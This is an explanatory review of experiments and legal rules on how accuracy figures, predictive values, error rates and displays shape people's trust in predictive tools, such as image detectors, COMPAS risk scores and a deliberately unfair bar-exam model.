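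About three quarters of people get Bayesian reasoning problems wrong even when the figures are given as natural frequencies (counts), if they have no visual aid. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many of them converted the counts back into percentages and then could not finish the problem. Teaching helps, and the benefit lasts longer if the teaching uses counts. Fenwick and colleagues describe a one-hour class in which some medical students learned to draw trees of counts and others learned the formula. Two months later, 47% of those taught to draw trees could still solve such problems, compared with 16% of those taught the formula.

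A simpler solution is for the designer to tell the editor that 48% of flags are right. A designer who can write out the counts knows the base rate, and so can calculate this figure.

### What people do with each figure

These experiments tested whether people could calculate a probability, but users of a predictive system have to make decisions. Du and colleagues tested how different performance figures affect what people do. They recruited 61 university students and analysed results from 60, an average of 20 for each kind of figure.

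In a simulation of drone surveillance, the students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while looking for a person in four photographs from the drones. They could see only one display at a time, and switching took half a second, so they lost control of the circle whenever they looked at the photographs. An automated detector gave the warning "Danger" when it recognised a person and was otherwise silent. The students could accept its result or check the photographs themselves.

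Each trial lasted ten seconds and was worth up to 10 points for tracking and 5 for detection. Each student did 50 trials with a poorer detector and 50 with a better one. A person appeared in 30% of the trials. The students learned one of these sets of figures about the detectors:

| Figures | Poorer detector | Better detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 90% |
| Predictive values | 54% of alerts and 92% of silences are right | 78% of alerts and 97% of silences are right |
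| Hit rate and correct-rejection rate | 87% and 69% | 93% and 89% |

The correct-rejection rate is one minus the false positive rate, so the false positive rates were 31% and 11%. The researchers taught each student what the figures meant and had them work through an example until they got it right. The figures stayed on screen throughout, and the students got feedback on their performance after every trial.

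The next table shows how often students accepted the detector's verdict without checking, and their average score per trial. The first number in each cell is for the poorer detector and the second for the better one.

| Figures | Accepted alerts | Accepted silences | Score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 32%, 58% | 47%, 80% | 10.58, 12.15 |
| Predictive values | 18%, 48% | 84%, 91% | 10.97, 12.22 |
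| Hit rate and correct-rejection rate | 33%, 55% | 38%, 60% | 9.93, 11.38 |

Students who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates treated the poorer detector's alerts and silences almost alike, although 92% of its silences were right and only 54% of its alerts were. Students who knew the predictive values checked most alerts and accepted most silences. With both detectors, they accepted significantly more silences than the hit-rate group did. They and the students who knew only the accuracy had significantly higher total scores than the hit-rate group.

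The better scores came from tracking, because students who checked less often kept better control of the circle. Detection scores, trust ratings and the share of alerts accepted did not differ significantly between the groups. Du and colleagues conclude that people relied on the detector more appropriately when they knew its predictive values or accuracy, and that designers should avoid presenting hit and correct-rejection rates directly. The evidence that knowing the accuracy improved reliance is weaker than the evidence that it improved scores, because the paper reports no significant difference in how often the accuracy and hit-rate groups accepted the detector's silence.

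The researchers took the predictive value as the ideal acceptance rate, so if silences are right 92% of the time, people should accept 92% of them. This is the same mistake as following a 75% accurate model 75% of the time. With the poorer detector, 2 of the 26 silences missed a person. Finding that person was worth at most 5 points, so checking after a silence gained less than 0.4 points on average. If a check lowered the tracking score by more than that, students should have accepted every silence, and if by less, they should have checked every one. Checking after an alert gained up to 2.3 points on average, because 11 of the 24 alerts were false. Students with the predictive values were therefore right to make most of their checks after alerts.

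Du and colleagues attribute the hit-rate group's poor results to the difficulty of combining those rates with a base rate the students were not given. Some students may also have misread the rates, despite the training. A student who thought a correct-rejection rate of 69% meant that the system was right 69% of the time when it was silent would have had good reason to keep checking.

The results may not apply to real systems, where threats are usually much rarer than the experiment's 30%. Du and colleagues expect predictive values to help more when threats are rarer, because the detector would be silent most of the time, but they did not test this. They also note that future experiments could tell people the base rate or give them counts, either of which might make error rates easier to use.

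### Reading a confusion matrix

Another option is to show people the whole confusion matrix and let them find the figure they need. Shen and colleagues tested this with ProPublica's COMPAS data in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices*. They first interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 to find out what made a standard matrix hard to read. All seven interviewees and 98% of the survey respondents had trouble with terms such as "false positive". About half the respondents could not tell which way to read the table, and nearly as many confused a total with one of its parts, such as all positives with true positives.

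The researchers then asked 483 people 11 questions about an algorithm's performance on two groups of defendants. Each person saw one of five displays. One was the standard matrix, and another was the same matrix with plain labels, such as "re-offended" and "labeled high risk". The other three were a tree diagram, a flow chart and a bar chart, all with the plain labels.

| Display | Average correct answers out of 11 | Change |
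|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 6.65 | |
| Matrix with plain labels | 8.18 | 1.54 more than the standard matrix |
| Flow chart | 8.9 | 0.73 more than the matrix with plain labels |
| Bar chart | 8.6 | no significant change from the matrix with plain labels |
| Tree diagram | 8.2 | no significant change from the matrix with plain labels |

Plain labels helped most and take no extra effort. They also raised ratings of how easy the display was to understand from 2.9 to 5.1 out of 7. The flow chart improved answers further but did not raise ratings, perhaps because it was less familiar than a table.

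Plain labels helped mainly on the four easiest questions, which asked people to read a single number off the display. The average score on these rose from 2.75 to 3.58 out of 4. Another four questions asked people to compare the groups or work out a percentage. Two of these asked for the false positive rate and the share of flags that were wrong, which readers confuse more often than any other two fractions. The average on this set went from 2.63 to 2.86 with plain labels, which was not a significant difference. The flow chart added another 0.3.

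The last three questions, about new defendants, again concerned the false positive rate, which is the chance that someone who would not reoffend is labelled high risk. None covered the chance that a defendant labelled high risk would reoffend, which is what a judge wants to know. The experiment therefore shows that better displays help people understand a false positive rate, but it provides little evidence about whether they can use one to assess a high-risk label.

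### Predictive values that don't travel

Giving users the predictive value spares them the arithmetic, but the figure changes with the base rate, as it did for Model A. The newsroom's detector, with its 90% hit rate and 1% false positive rate, would do this with 10,000 images in four different places:

| Share of images that are synthetic | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Predictive value | Accuracy |
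|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% | 98.1% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% | 94.5% |

As synthetic images become more common, the flags become far more reliable while accuracy falls slightly.

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects AI-written essays. Its example has the same error rates as the airport security aid, so only about 16% of flags are correct if 1% of essays are AI-written, but 95% are correct if half are. Two teachers at one school could see rates this different if one checked every essay and the other checked only those that already looked suspicious.

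The base rate can also be wrong in the original data, as it was in ProPublica's. With the corrected base rate and the same error rates, a little over half of COMPAS's flags would have been right, instead of the 61% that ProPublica reported.

Error rates carry over to new settings better than predictive values do, because they stay the same when only the base rate changes. But they can change a great deal when the cases themselves are different. Jia and colleagues report that an image detector called SAFE was 88.4% accurate on images from generators that were new to it, but only 58.6% accurate on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

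A vendor could publish the error rates together with a table like the one above, so that users could look up the row for their own base rate. Many users don't know their base rate, but they can estimate it from how often the detector flags something:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (hit rate − false positive rate)

If the newsroom's detector flags 189 images in 10,000, the estimated base rate is (1.89% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 1%. When the outcome is rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change this estimate substantially. If the true false positive rate were 1.5%, the same 189 flags would imply a base rate of about 0.4%, and only 21% of the flags would be correct.

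### Graded alarms

An editor who knows that 48% of flags are right still doesn't know which ones. A graded alarm, which is a coarse form of confidence score, gives her some idea by using several levels of warning instead of one. Suppose the detector sorted its 189 flags like this:

| Message | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very likely synthetic" | 60 | 6 | 91% |
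| "Possibly synthetic" | 30 | 93 | 24% |

If the editor had time to investigate only 66 flagged images, she would find 60 synthetic ones by picking the 66 in the first row, but about 31 by picking at random.

According to Du and colleagues' review of earlier experiments, people generally trusted and followed alerts more when the alerts signalled a higher likelihood. But in one study they describe, people were no better at telling targets from noise when rings on a simulated sonar display showed how likely a target was.

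A recent experiment suggests that the value of graded alarms depends on how accurate the system is. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* compared a simple alarm ("danger" or "safe") with a four-level one ("danger", "warning", "possible-safe" or "safe") for people searching X-ray images of baggage for threats. The system was 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. With the simple alarm, people distinguished dangerous bags from harmless ones better as the system's accuracy increased. With the graded alarm, they improved between 70% and 80% but did worse at 90%.

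The study's explanation is that grades help people overrule a mediocre system but give them needless extra decisions when the system is nearly always right. Participants' opinions fitted this explanation. They preferred the graded alarm with the 70% system, but with the 90% system they most trusted a third design, which showed them only the bags it judged dangerous. The evidence is thin because the researchers analysed only 18 people, six at each level of accuracy. The drop at 90% is therefore partly a comparison between two different groups of six.

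The study recommends graded alarms for systems of modest accuracy and simpler designs for highly accurate ones. That advice may not suit settings where threats are rare. In the experiment, 30% of the bags contained a threat. At that rate, if a system correctly classifies 90% of the bags with threats and 90% of those without, 79% of its alarms would be right. At a checkpoint where one bag in 100 contains a threat, only 8% would be right, and staff would have much more reason to want help telling true alarms from false ones.

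Grades also depend on the base rate. In a newsroom where only one image in 1,000 is synthetic, the detector would mark about 12 images in 10,000 "very likely synthetic", and about six of those would be real. *Who Wrote This?* warns that likelihoods for AI-written essays can be correct for a collection with equal numbers of human and AI texts but wrong for a classroom. The designers would have to reset the likelihood behind each message for each place that uses the detector.

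## Can correct performance figures make an unfair model look fair?

A performance figure can be true and easy to understand but leave out the most important fact. In Correll and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a lot of correct information about a blatantly discriminatory model trusted and followed it more than people who saw very little. The display as a whole explains more of this difference than the accuracy figures do.

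### An accuracy needs a baseline

Correll and colleagues deliberately built an unfair model, which predicts that every Black man will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. It uses no other information about the candidates, not even their grades. On records of about 20,000 people who took the exam in the 1990s, its predictions were correct 93.7% of the time.

A rule that always predicts the more common outcome, here a pass, would have been right 94.8% of the time. This accuracy is called the baseline. The model makes 6.3 mistakes per 100 candidates, about a fifth more than the baseline rule's 5.2.

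The rarer one of the outcomes is, the higher the baseline, so a model with a high accuracy may be adding less than one with a modest accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | Baseline | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, the invented recidivism model | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| COMPAS, any new arrest, by ProPublica's counts | 65% | 55% | +10 |
| COMPAS, arrest for violent crime | 89% | 89% | about 0 |
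| Newsroom image detector, 1% of images synthetic | 98.9% | 99% | −0.1 |
| Bar exam model | 93.7% | 94.8% | −1.1 |

Even the second row makes COMPAS look better than it is. With the corrected base rate of 36.2%, a rule that flagged nobody would be right about 64% of the time, nearly as often as COMPAS.

The baseline is only a reference point for judging a model's accuracy, so a model that falls short of it can still be useful. The airport aid that catches 95 of every 100 threats is 95% accurate, while an aid that never sounded an alarm would be 99% accurate but catch nothing.

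Researchers sometimes leave base rates out on purpose. Tong and colleagues did not tell participants how common cancer was in each racial group, because interpreting those rates would have required recognising that a model can score well by always predicting "no cancer" when cancer is rare. Participants therefore compared accuracies of 88% and 78% without knowing whether either was better than no model.

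### Three displays of one model

Correll and colleagues recruited people online and analysed the answers of 83. Each person read profiles of eight bar candidates, saw the model's prediction for each, and judged whether the candidate would pass. The predictions were the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three displays:

- 28 people saw a basic display, with the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on the computer scientists who had built the model.
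- 27 people also saw statistics on the model's performance.
- 28 people saw all of this, plus charts of how the candidate compared with others on each characteristic, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

The performance statistics were "global", covering all candidates together. Correll and colleagues based their confusion matrix on one in *AdViCE*, a tool that Gomez, Holter and colleagues (2021) built to help data scientists check their models. Users of that tool can click on a cell of the matrix, such as the wrong flags, to select the cases in it. Anyone who did this with the bar exam model would find that all the predicted failures were Black men, which can't be seen from the totals alone.

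The profiles of similar candidates also hid the rule. They showed each person's real exam result instead of the model's prediction, so participants could not see that the model had predicted failure for every Black man in the set. Correll and colleagues call such material "trust junk", a term from earlier work on charts that raise trust without giving useful information about the model.

The paper reports one average for the first two displays together on agreement and on satisfaction:

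| Measure | Basic display | With performance statistics | With everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 69.5% (both displays) | | 82.6% |
| Self-reported trust | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 26.4 (both displays) | | 34.2 |
| Racial fairness, from 1 to 7 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Only the full display clearly raised agreement, trust and satisfaction. Trust among people who saw the performance statistics without the rest of the display fell between that of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. Correll and colleagues write in their discussion that the accuracy information and the details of the training data led to more agreement and trust, but their results don't show that the accuracy information caused the increase.

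The performance statistics seem to have made a difference by themselves only to ratings of racial fairness, which rose by 0.9 points when the statistics appeared and did not rise further with the full display. This is weak evidence, because the researchers asked four questions about fairness and found no significant differences on the other three, which concerned gender, bias in general and ethics. If the displays had made no difference to any of the four and the answers were unrelated, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least one result this strong. But ratings on all four questions tended to be a little higher for people who saw more information, and with groups of 28 the experiment had a good chance of detecting only effects of about 0.75 or more (Cohen's d). The accuracy figures may well have raised trust by an amount that the experiment was too small to detect.

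Participants' comments also suggest that extra information distracted them from the unfairness. Of the 28 people who saw the basic display, 12 mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out the rule, and only three people came close. One participant wrote that the model was fair because "it has no racial or gender bias".

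Participants judged 67% of the candidates correctly and agreed with the model 74% of the time, and when they were wrong they had usually followed it. These averages imply that the model was wrong about three or four of the eight candidates, far more often than expected from its 93.7% accuracy. A participant who took that figure at face value had good reason to follow the model, as Suresh and colleagues' participants did when half the recommendations they saw were wrong.

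The result is harder to apply to other models because this one is so extreme. No law school would knowingly adopt a rule like this, and a real model that used race would probably combine it with test scores and grades. Its unfairness would be harder to spot, so people might be more likely to miss it when shown accurate but irrelevant information. But it would also do less harm to each Black candidate, so there would be less unfairness to miss.

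### The error rates that would have exposed it

The bar exam model predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. If a predicted failure counts as a positive, the false positive rate is the share of people who pass the exam whom the model expected to fail. That rate is 100% for Black men and 0% for everyone else, which is plainly unfair.

An overall false positive rate, by contrast, would have made the model look excellent. How low it is depends on how many Black men took the exam, which the two accuracies allow us to estimate. According to *Predictors of Bar Passage*, a summary of the law school study that produced the data, 77.6% of Black candidates eventually passed. Pass rates did not differ between men and women, so suppose that 77.6% of Black men passed too. Compared with predicting a pass for everyone, the model gains the Black men who failed and loses those who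 passed, a net loss of 55.2 correct predictions for every 100 Black men. The total loss is 1.1 points of accuracy, so about 2% of the candidates must have been Black men. Among 10,000 candidates, that means about 200 Black men, of whom about 155 passed:

| Group | People who passed | Wrongly expected to fail | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 9,480 | 155 | 1.6% |
| Black candidates | 460 | 155 | 34% |
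| Black men | 155 | 155 | 100% |
| Everyone except Black men | 9,325 | 0 | 0% |

A reader who saw only the first row might think the model hardly ever wronged anyone. Splitting the rate by race reveals a serious problem but understates it, because the rate for Black candidates includes Black women, whom the model treats like everyone else. Splitting it by sex would reveal very little. If half the candidates were men, the rate would be about 3% for men and 0% for women. This is why Mitchell and colleagues want developers to report results for combinations of groups as well as for each group.

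Like the false positive rate, accuracy reveals the unfairness once it is split by group. The model is about 22% accurate for Black men and 95% accurate for everyone else. Its predictive value would have raised suspicion without any split, since only about 45 of the 200 people it expected to fail did so. That figure shows that most of the model's flags were wrong, but it doesn't show whom the model flagged.

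Reporting a baseline would not always have revealed the problem. If 60% of the Black men had failed, the same rule would have been slightly more accurate than predicting a pass for everyone, and reporting both accuracies would have made the model look useful. Its false positive rate would still have been 100% for Black men and 0% for everyone else. Users would need error rates for each group to see whom the model's mistakes harm.

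Correll and colleagues did not show any participants the split rates. It seems very likely that participants would have objected to them, since Harrison and colleagues' participants cared about much smaller gaps. Measuring error rates for a small group also requires a large test. A vendor who tried a model on 500 candidates would have only about ten Black men among them, too few to estimate error rates reliably for a less extreme model.

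### Text, charts and warnings

The same figures can also lead to different choices depending on how designers present them. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, had 1,945 Americans across three experiments choose which of two models should invest money. One model had earned the same return for men and women, while the other had earned a higher average return but favoured one sex. For example, the fair model might have returned 50% to everyone, and the biased model 40% to men and 80% to women.

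In the first experiment, with 1,326 people, participants picked the fair model 49.8% of the time when they read the returns in a sentence and 34.8% of the time when they saw them in a bar chart. Gaba and colleagues argue that numbers in text make it easy to work out the difference in returns between men and women, whereas a chart draws the eye to the tallest bar, which belongs to the biased model.

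The advantage of text over charts did not hold up in the second experiment, in which 410 people saw eight wordings or four styles of chart. Participants chose the fair model slightly more often with charts (42.7%) than with text (41.0%). Gaba and colleagues say the experiments aren't comparable, because the second used only two sizes of bias and the first used many. But if the advantage of text disappears when the sizes change, designers can't count on it. Most of the wordings made little difference, although the researchers had expected counts such as "1 out of 4" to make the gap between men and women more obvious.

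Who gained from the bias affected participants' choice of model more than the format did. In the first experiment, when participants were investing for themselves and the biased model favoured their own sex, 17% of men and 26% of women chose the fair model. When the biased model favoured the other sex, 50% of men and 69% of women chose the fair one. Participants had no real money at stake, so these figures may understate the effect of self-interest.

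Another comparison of text and charts seems to point the other way. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) recruited 80 people and analysed the answers of 75. They asked which facts about a person an algorithm should be allowed to use, such as the number of earlier convictions for predicting recidivism or loan size for predicting default. Participants saw data on each fact either summarised in text or plotted in a scatterplot, and were more willing to include a fact when they read about it in text.

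The researchers suggest that the dots made differences between groups clearer. If so, the effect should have been strongest for age, which participants could view separately by race or sex. Instead it was reversed, and people were more willing to include age when they saw the dots. Some people may instead have rejected what they couldn't follow. Participants were least confident when the dots were also split by outcome, and one called the graphs "incredibly difficult for me to decipher". The study is about a model's inputs rather than its errors, so it is only indirect evidence about how to display error rates.

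Telling people outright that a model was biased had a larger and more troubling effect. In Gaba and colleagues' third experiment, 209 people saw the bar charts, sometimes with the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" above one of the models.

| Warning | Share who chose the fair model |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| Above the biased model | 54.2% |
| Above the fair model | 25.4% |

In the last row, people avoided the fair model because of a false label, although the chart beside it showed equal returns for men and women. A warning can therefore help people who would otherwise miss a bias, but it also gives whoever writes it a lot of influence over which model people choose. A vendor could presumably use a false label to make people trust a biased model, though the experiment did not test that.

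Some of the same researchers later tested explanations of what a model bases its decisions on. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people explanations of a model that recommended loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women. People who understood the explanations better tended to trust the model less, apparently because they noticed that it used applicants' sex. When the researchers added explicit figures for how strongly each fact had influenced a decision, people understood the model much better (Cohen's d = 0.68), saw slightly more bias (0.22) and trusted it slightly less (−0.26).

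Seeing more information made participants in the loan experiment trust the unfair model less, but it made participants in Correll and colleagues' bar exam study trust theirs more. This is probably because the added figures in the loan experiment included the weight the model gave to sex, while the bar exam displays left out anything that would reveal the model's reliance on race. More detail helps users judge fairness only if it covers how the model treats different groups.

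When Kaufman and colleagues switched to a model that recommended loans to men and women at nearly equal rates, people trusted it more (d = 0.44), so good displays did not simply make everybody suspicious. Some people still called the model discriminatory because they could see sex among its inputs.

The design of a display could also hide bias without any false statement. Another comparison used the same model with two displays, one stripped down and one with extra graphs that appeared when people moved the mouse over a fact. People who saw the extra graphs understood the model about equally well but perceived less bias (d = −0.27) and trusted it more (d = 0.20). According to *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), research on visualising AI models has traditionally aimed to enhance trust. A designer with that aim would have picked the version with the extra graphs.

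## What courts are told about risk scores, and whether it changes decisions

The best-known American ruling on risk scores requires that judges receive written warnings about them, but it does not require an accuracy figure or error rate. Starting in December 2027, the European Union will require vendors of such tools to state how accurate the tools are. Most evidence on whether this information would change decisions comes from experiments with lay people.

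### The Loomis warnings

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that his sentence was unlawful because the judge had considered a COMPAS risk assessment. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept its formula secret, so Loomis could not check how the software had weighed the facts about him. The court upheld the sentence but required a written notice in any presentence report (the background report a judge reads before sentencing) that contains a COMPAS assessment.

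The notice limits what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely be supervised in the community. The notice should also give five cautions:

- The maker has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the software weighs factors and calculates scores.
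- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has finished checking it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment.
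- The tool was meant for the prison service's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

None of these contains a number, although the court had some available. A footnote in its opinion cites studies that put COMPAS's predictive validity between 0.50 and 0.73, apparently on the ranking measure where 0.50 is no better than chance. The opinion also describes ProPublica's finding about Black defendants without giving the false positive rates. The court said it was "not in a position to evaluate" the reliability of the research.

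Without figures, a judge would struggle to act on the caution about minority offenders. She might discount high scores for Black defendants, although by ProPublica's counts COMPAS's flags were correct about as often for Black defendants as for white ones.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also criticised her colleagues for refusing a brief from Northpointe on the accuracy of COMPAS, writing that "the court needed all the help it could get".

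The case provides little evidence on whether the scores affect sentences. The trial judge cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He later said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same". He may have been right, but he was defending a sentence under challenge, and people do not always know what influenced them.

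### The European duty to state accuracy

The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. Article 13 requires vendors of high-risk systems to state in their instructions the system's accuracy, "including its metrics", and any known circumstances that could affect it. Article 15 repeats the duty to declare accuracy levels and the relevant measures. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* examples of high-risk systems include tools that criminal courts use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend.

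These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply to recidivism tools from 2 December 2027. A grace period covers types of system already on the market by then, as long as their design does not change significantly.

Because the Act lets vendors choose which measures to report, the maker of a tool like COMPAS could state its predictive value and leave out its error rates. Vendors must report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". The instructions are for the organisation that uses the system, which for a risk tool could be a court administration. Article 13 does not require the figures to appear beside the score a judge reads.

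### Lay people with a 68% accurate tool

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, came close to testing whether an accuracy figure affects decisions about defendants. They gave 103 Americans short descriptions of 50 defendants from ProPublica's data and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. Participants answered, saw a computer program's prediction and answered again. They read in the instructions, and again beside every prediction, that the program was right for 68% of defendants. The researchers believed that *Loomis* requires judges to receive such a figure, although the court's notice does not include one.

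Participants were right 60.2% of the time before seeing the program's advice and 61.6% afterwards, although they would have scored 68% by always following it. They initially disagreed with the program in 1,458 of 5,150 answers, and the advice reduced these disagreements by only 20%. The researchers suspect that the modest accuracy figure led people to discount the advice, but they could not confirm this because everyone saw the figure.

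They also report that people were more likely to change their minds when the program predicted no new crime. In absolute numbers this is true: participants changed to "will not reoffend" 260 times and to "will reoffend" 130 times. However, they had far more opportunities to change in the first direction, because they expected more reoffending than the program did:

| Program's prediction | Disagreements before the advice | Disagreements after | Reduction |
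|---|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 309 | 229 | 26% |
| Will not reoffend | 1,149 | 939 | 18% |

By this measure, people gave the program's flags more weight than its all-clears. That was sensible, because the flags were right 75% of the time and the all-clears 65%, though participants knew neither figure. These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts, which imply that the program flagged 16 of the 50 defendants, 12 of them correctly, and missed 12 of the 24 who reoffended. (The text gives the number flagged as 18, but only 16 fits both the table of answers and the 68% accuracy.)

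In a second study, participants learned after every case whether the defendant had reoffended. This feedback did not make them follow the advice more, and it made no difference whether the program was mostly right or mostly wrong in the early cases. Observed accuracy mattered a great deal in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiments, but those had hundreds of participants, while this study had only 20 in each group.

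### Paying people to avoid one kind of error

The third study is the most relevant to error rates, because it gave people a reason to care about one type of mistake. Participants earned £0.20 for each correct answer. One group lost £0.50 for every wrong flag and £0.10 for every miss, and another group faced the reverse. Other groups earned a bonus for accuracy alone or for agreeing with the program. Each group again had 20 people. These are the results for their final answers:

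| Paid to | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus (first study) | 61.6% | 35% | 42% |
| Be right | 59.6% | 40% | 40% |
| Avoid wrong flags | 61.1% | 30% | 48% |
| Avoid misses | 58.4% | 49% | 34% |
| Follow the program, weaker incentive | 61.3% | 39% | 39% |
| Follow the program, stronger incentive | 64.5% | 30% | 42% |

The payments changed people's judgements even before they saw the program's prediction. Those paid to avoid wrong flags predicted reoffending about 7 percentage points less often than the group with no bonus, and those paid to avoid misses predicted it about 11 points more often. But people with no bonus changed their answer after seeing the program's prediction in 7.6% of cases, and neither payment altered this rate by more than two points. Only paying people to agree with the program had a clear effect, raising the rate by six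 to eight points.

The researchers counted all changes of answer together, so opposite shifts in how people treated flags and all-clears could have cancelled out. The result therefore does not show that people ignore the costs of errors when they use a tool.

The program was also much more useful to participants paid to avoid wrong flags than to those paid to avoid misses. Following it in all 50 cases would have earned the first group £3.60 each, compared with £2.80 for predicting that nobody would reoffend. It would have earned the second group £0.40 each, compared with £2.20 for predicting that everybody would. The program made three misses for every wrong flag, so the second group had good reason not to rely on its predictions that someone would not reoffend. They could not have learned this from the 68% accuracy figure. A better test would also tell participants the program's rate of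 each type of error.

### Knowing who is more accurate

An accuracy figure helps people decide whether to trust a risk tool over their own judgement only if they have some idea of their own accuracy. In Ben Green and Yiling Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019), people recruited through Mechanical Turk assessed pretrial defendants with help from a risk tool. Participants did worse than the tool even when they could see its predictions, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also found. Green and Chen's participants could not reliably judge the accuracy of their own predictions or the tool's.

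Green and Chen also found that participants responded to the tool differently depending on the defendant's race, tending to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. A tool's published error rates describe its own predictions, so a court could not use even complete and correct figures to determine how fair decisions would be once people used the tool.

People's opinions of a tool may not affect their decisions much either. Fine (2021), in *Publics' Perceptions of Machine Learning Based Risk Assessments*, gave 361 Americans an invented arson case in which the risk assessment came from either an expert or a machine-learning system. Participants had ethical concerns about the machine and discouraged its use in sentencing, but they recommended similar punishments in both cases. A second study, about bail, had the same result. Many people say they would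 prefer a human judge to a model, but Fine's results suggest that this preference may not make them discount a model's score.

### Telling jurors how often an AI system errs

Disclosing error rates had a much larger effect in an experiment about medical negligence. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions, an AI system had also examined the scan. Some participants were told how often the system's alerts, or its all-clears, were wrong.

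The table shows the share of participants who sided against the radiologist in the brain bleed case. The figure of about a third comes from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), and the others come from a summary by AZmed, a company that sells radiology software.

| AI system's result | No error rate given | Error rate given |
|---|---|---|
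| Found the bleed | 72.9% | 48.8% |
| Also missed the bleed | 50.0% | about a third |

When the AI had found the bleed, participants saw the radiologist as careless for disagreeing with it. Telling them that half of the system's alerts were wrong almost eliminated this disadvantage, probably because it gave the radiologist a good reason to doubt any particular alert. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its all-clears were wrong helped the radiologist too.

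These figures were not false positive or false negative rates, and the difference could matter a great deal in court. Suppose a system catches 95% of brain bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans. If one scan in 20 shows a bleed, half of the system's alerts will be wrong. The radiologist's lawyer could truthfully tell the jury that 50% of alerts are false, and the patient's lawyer that the false positive rate is 5%. The 50% figure is what matters for deciding whether it was reasonable to doubt an alert, but a juror who heard only the 5% figure might think the doctor had ignored a system that is almost never wrong.

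The experiment also tested only a figure that made the alerts look unreliable. If jurors had learned that just 5% of alerts were wrong, they might have judged the radiologist more harshly than jurors who heard no figure. Disclosing error rates would then help radiologists when the rates were high and plaintiffs when they were low.

The radiologist's own conduct can matter about as much. In a follow-up reported in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the AI had again flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed. 75% of mock jurors found fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked at it twice.

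Mock jurors resemble real jurors more closely than lay people resemble judges, but these participants read a short summary and did not deliberate together. They also judged whether a doctor had acted reasonably in the past, whereas a judge with a risk score has to decide what to do about a defendant's future. The results therefore do not show how an error rate would affect bail or sentencing.

### What judges can learn from their own cases

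A judge might learn how accurate a tool is by using it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model how this could change her willingness to follow it. In one model, she follows the tool less often as she sees it make more mistakes. For example, when she and the tool disagree, she might follow it 60% of the time if she has never seen it make a mistake, and five percentage points less for every ten points of observed error. If it had been wrong in 30% of the cases she had seen, she would follow it in 45% of disagreements.

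Raji and Liu also model a judge who follows the tool more when she sees its scores in a larger share of her cases, and another who follows it less when it labels too many people high risk. They prove that under any of these models, showing a score in one case can affect the judge's decisions in others. An experiment that shows scores in a random half of a judge's cases may therefore wrongly estimate what would happen if she saw them in every case.

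They then simulated judges using records from a real trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In the simulations, less accurate recommendations had less influence, but this followed from an assumption in the model and is not evidence that real judges behave this way. They based the assumption on other research, including Yin and colleagues' experiments.

Raji and Liu acknowledge that their model of lost trust does not work as written for pretrial decisions, because the judge never learns whether a detained person would have reoffended. This also biases what she can learn. Suppose she detained everyone flagged by Model A or Model B, the two invented models that are both 70% accurate, and released everyone else:

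| What happens to 1,000 defendants | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 540 | 780 |
| Released and did not reoffend | 420 | 540 |
| Share of all-clears that she sees were right | 78% | 69% |
| Wrongly detained, which she never discovers | 180 | 60 |

Model A would seem more reliable to a judge going by her own cases, because she would see Model B's extra misses but not the 120 people it spared from wrongful detention. Judges can't learn a tool's false positive rate from experience, which is a stronger reason to tell them the rate than any of the lay experiments provides.

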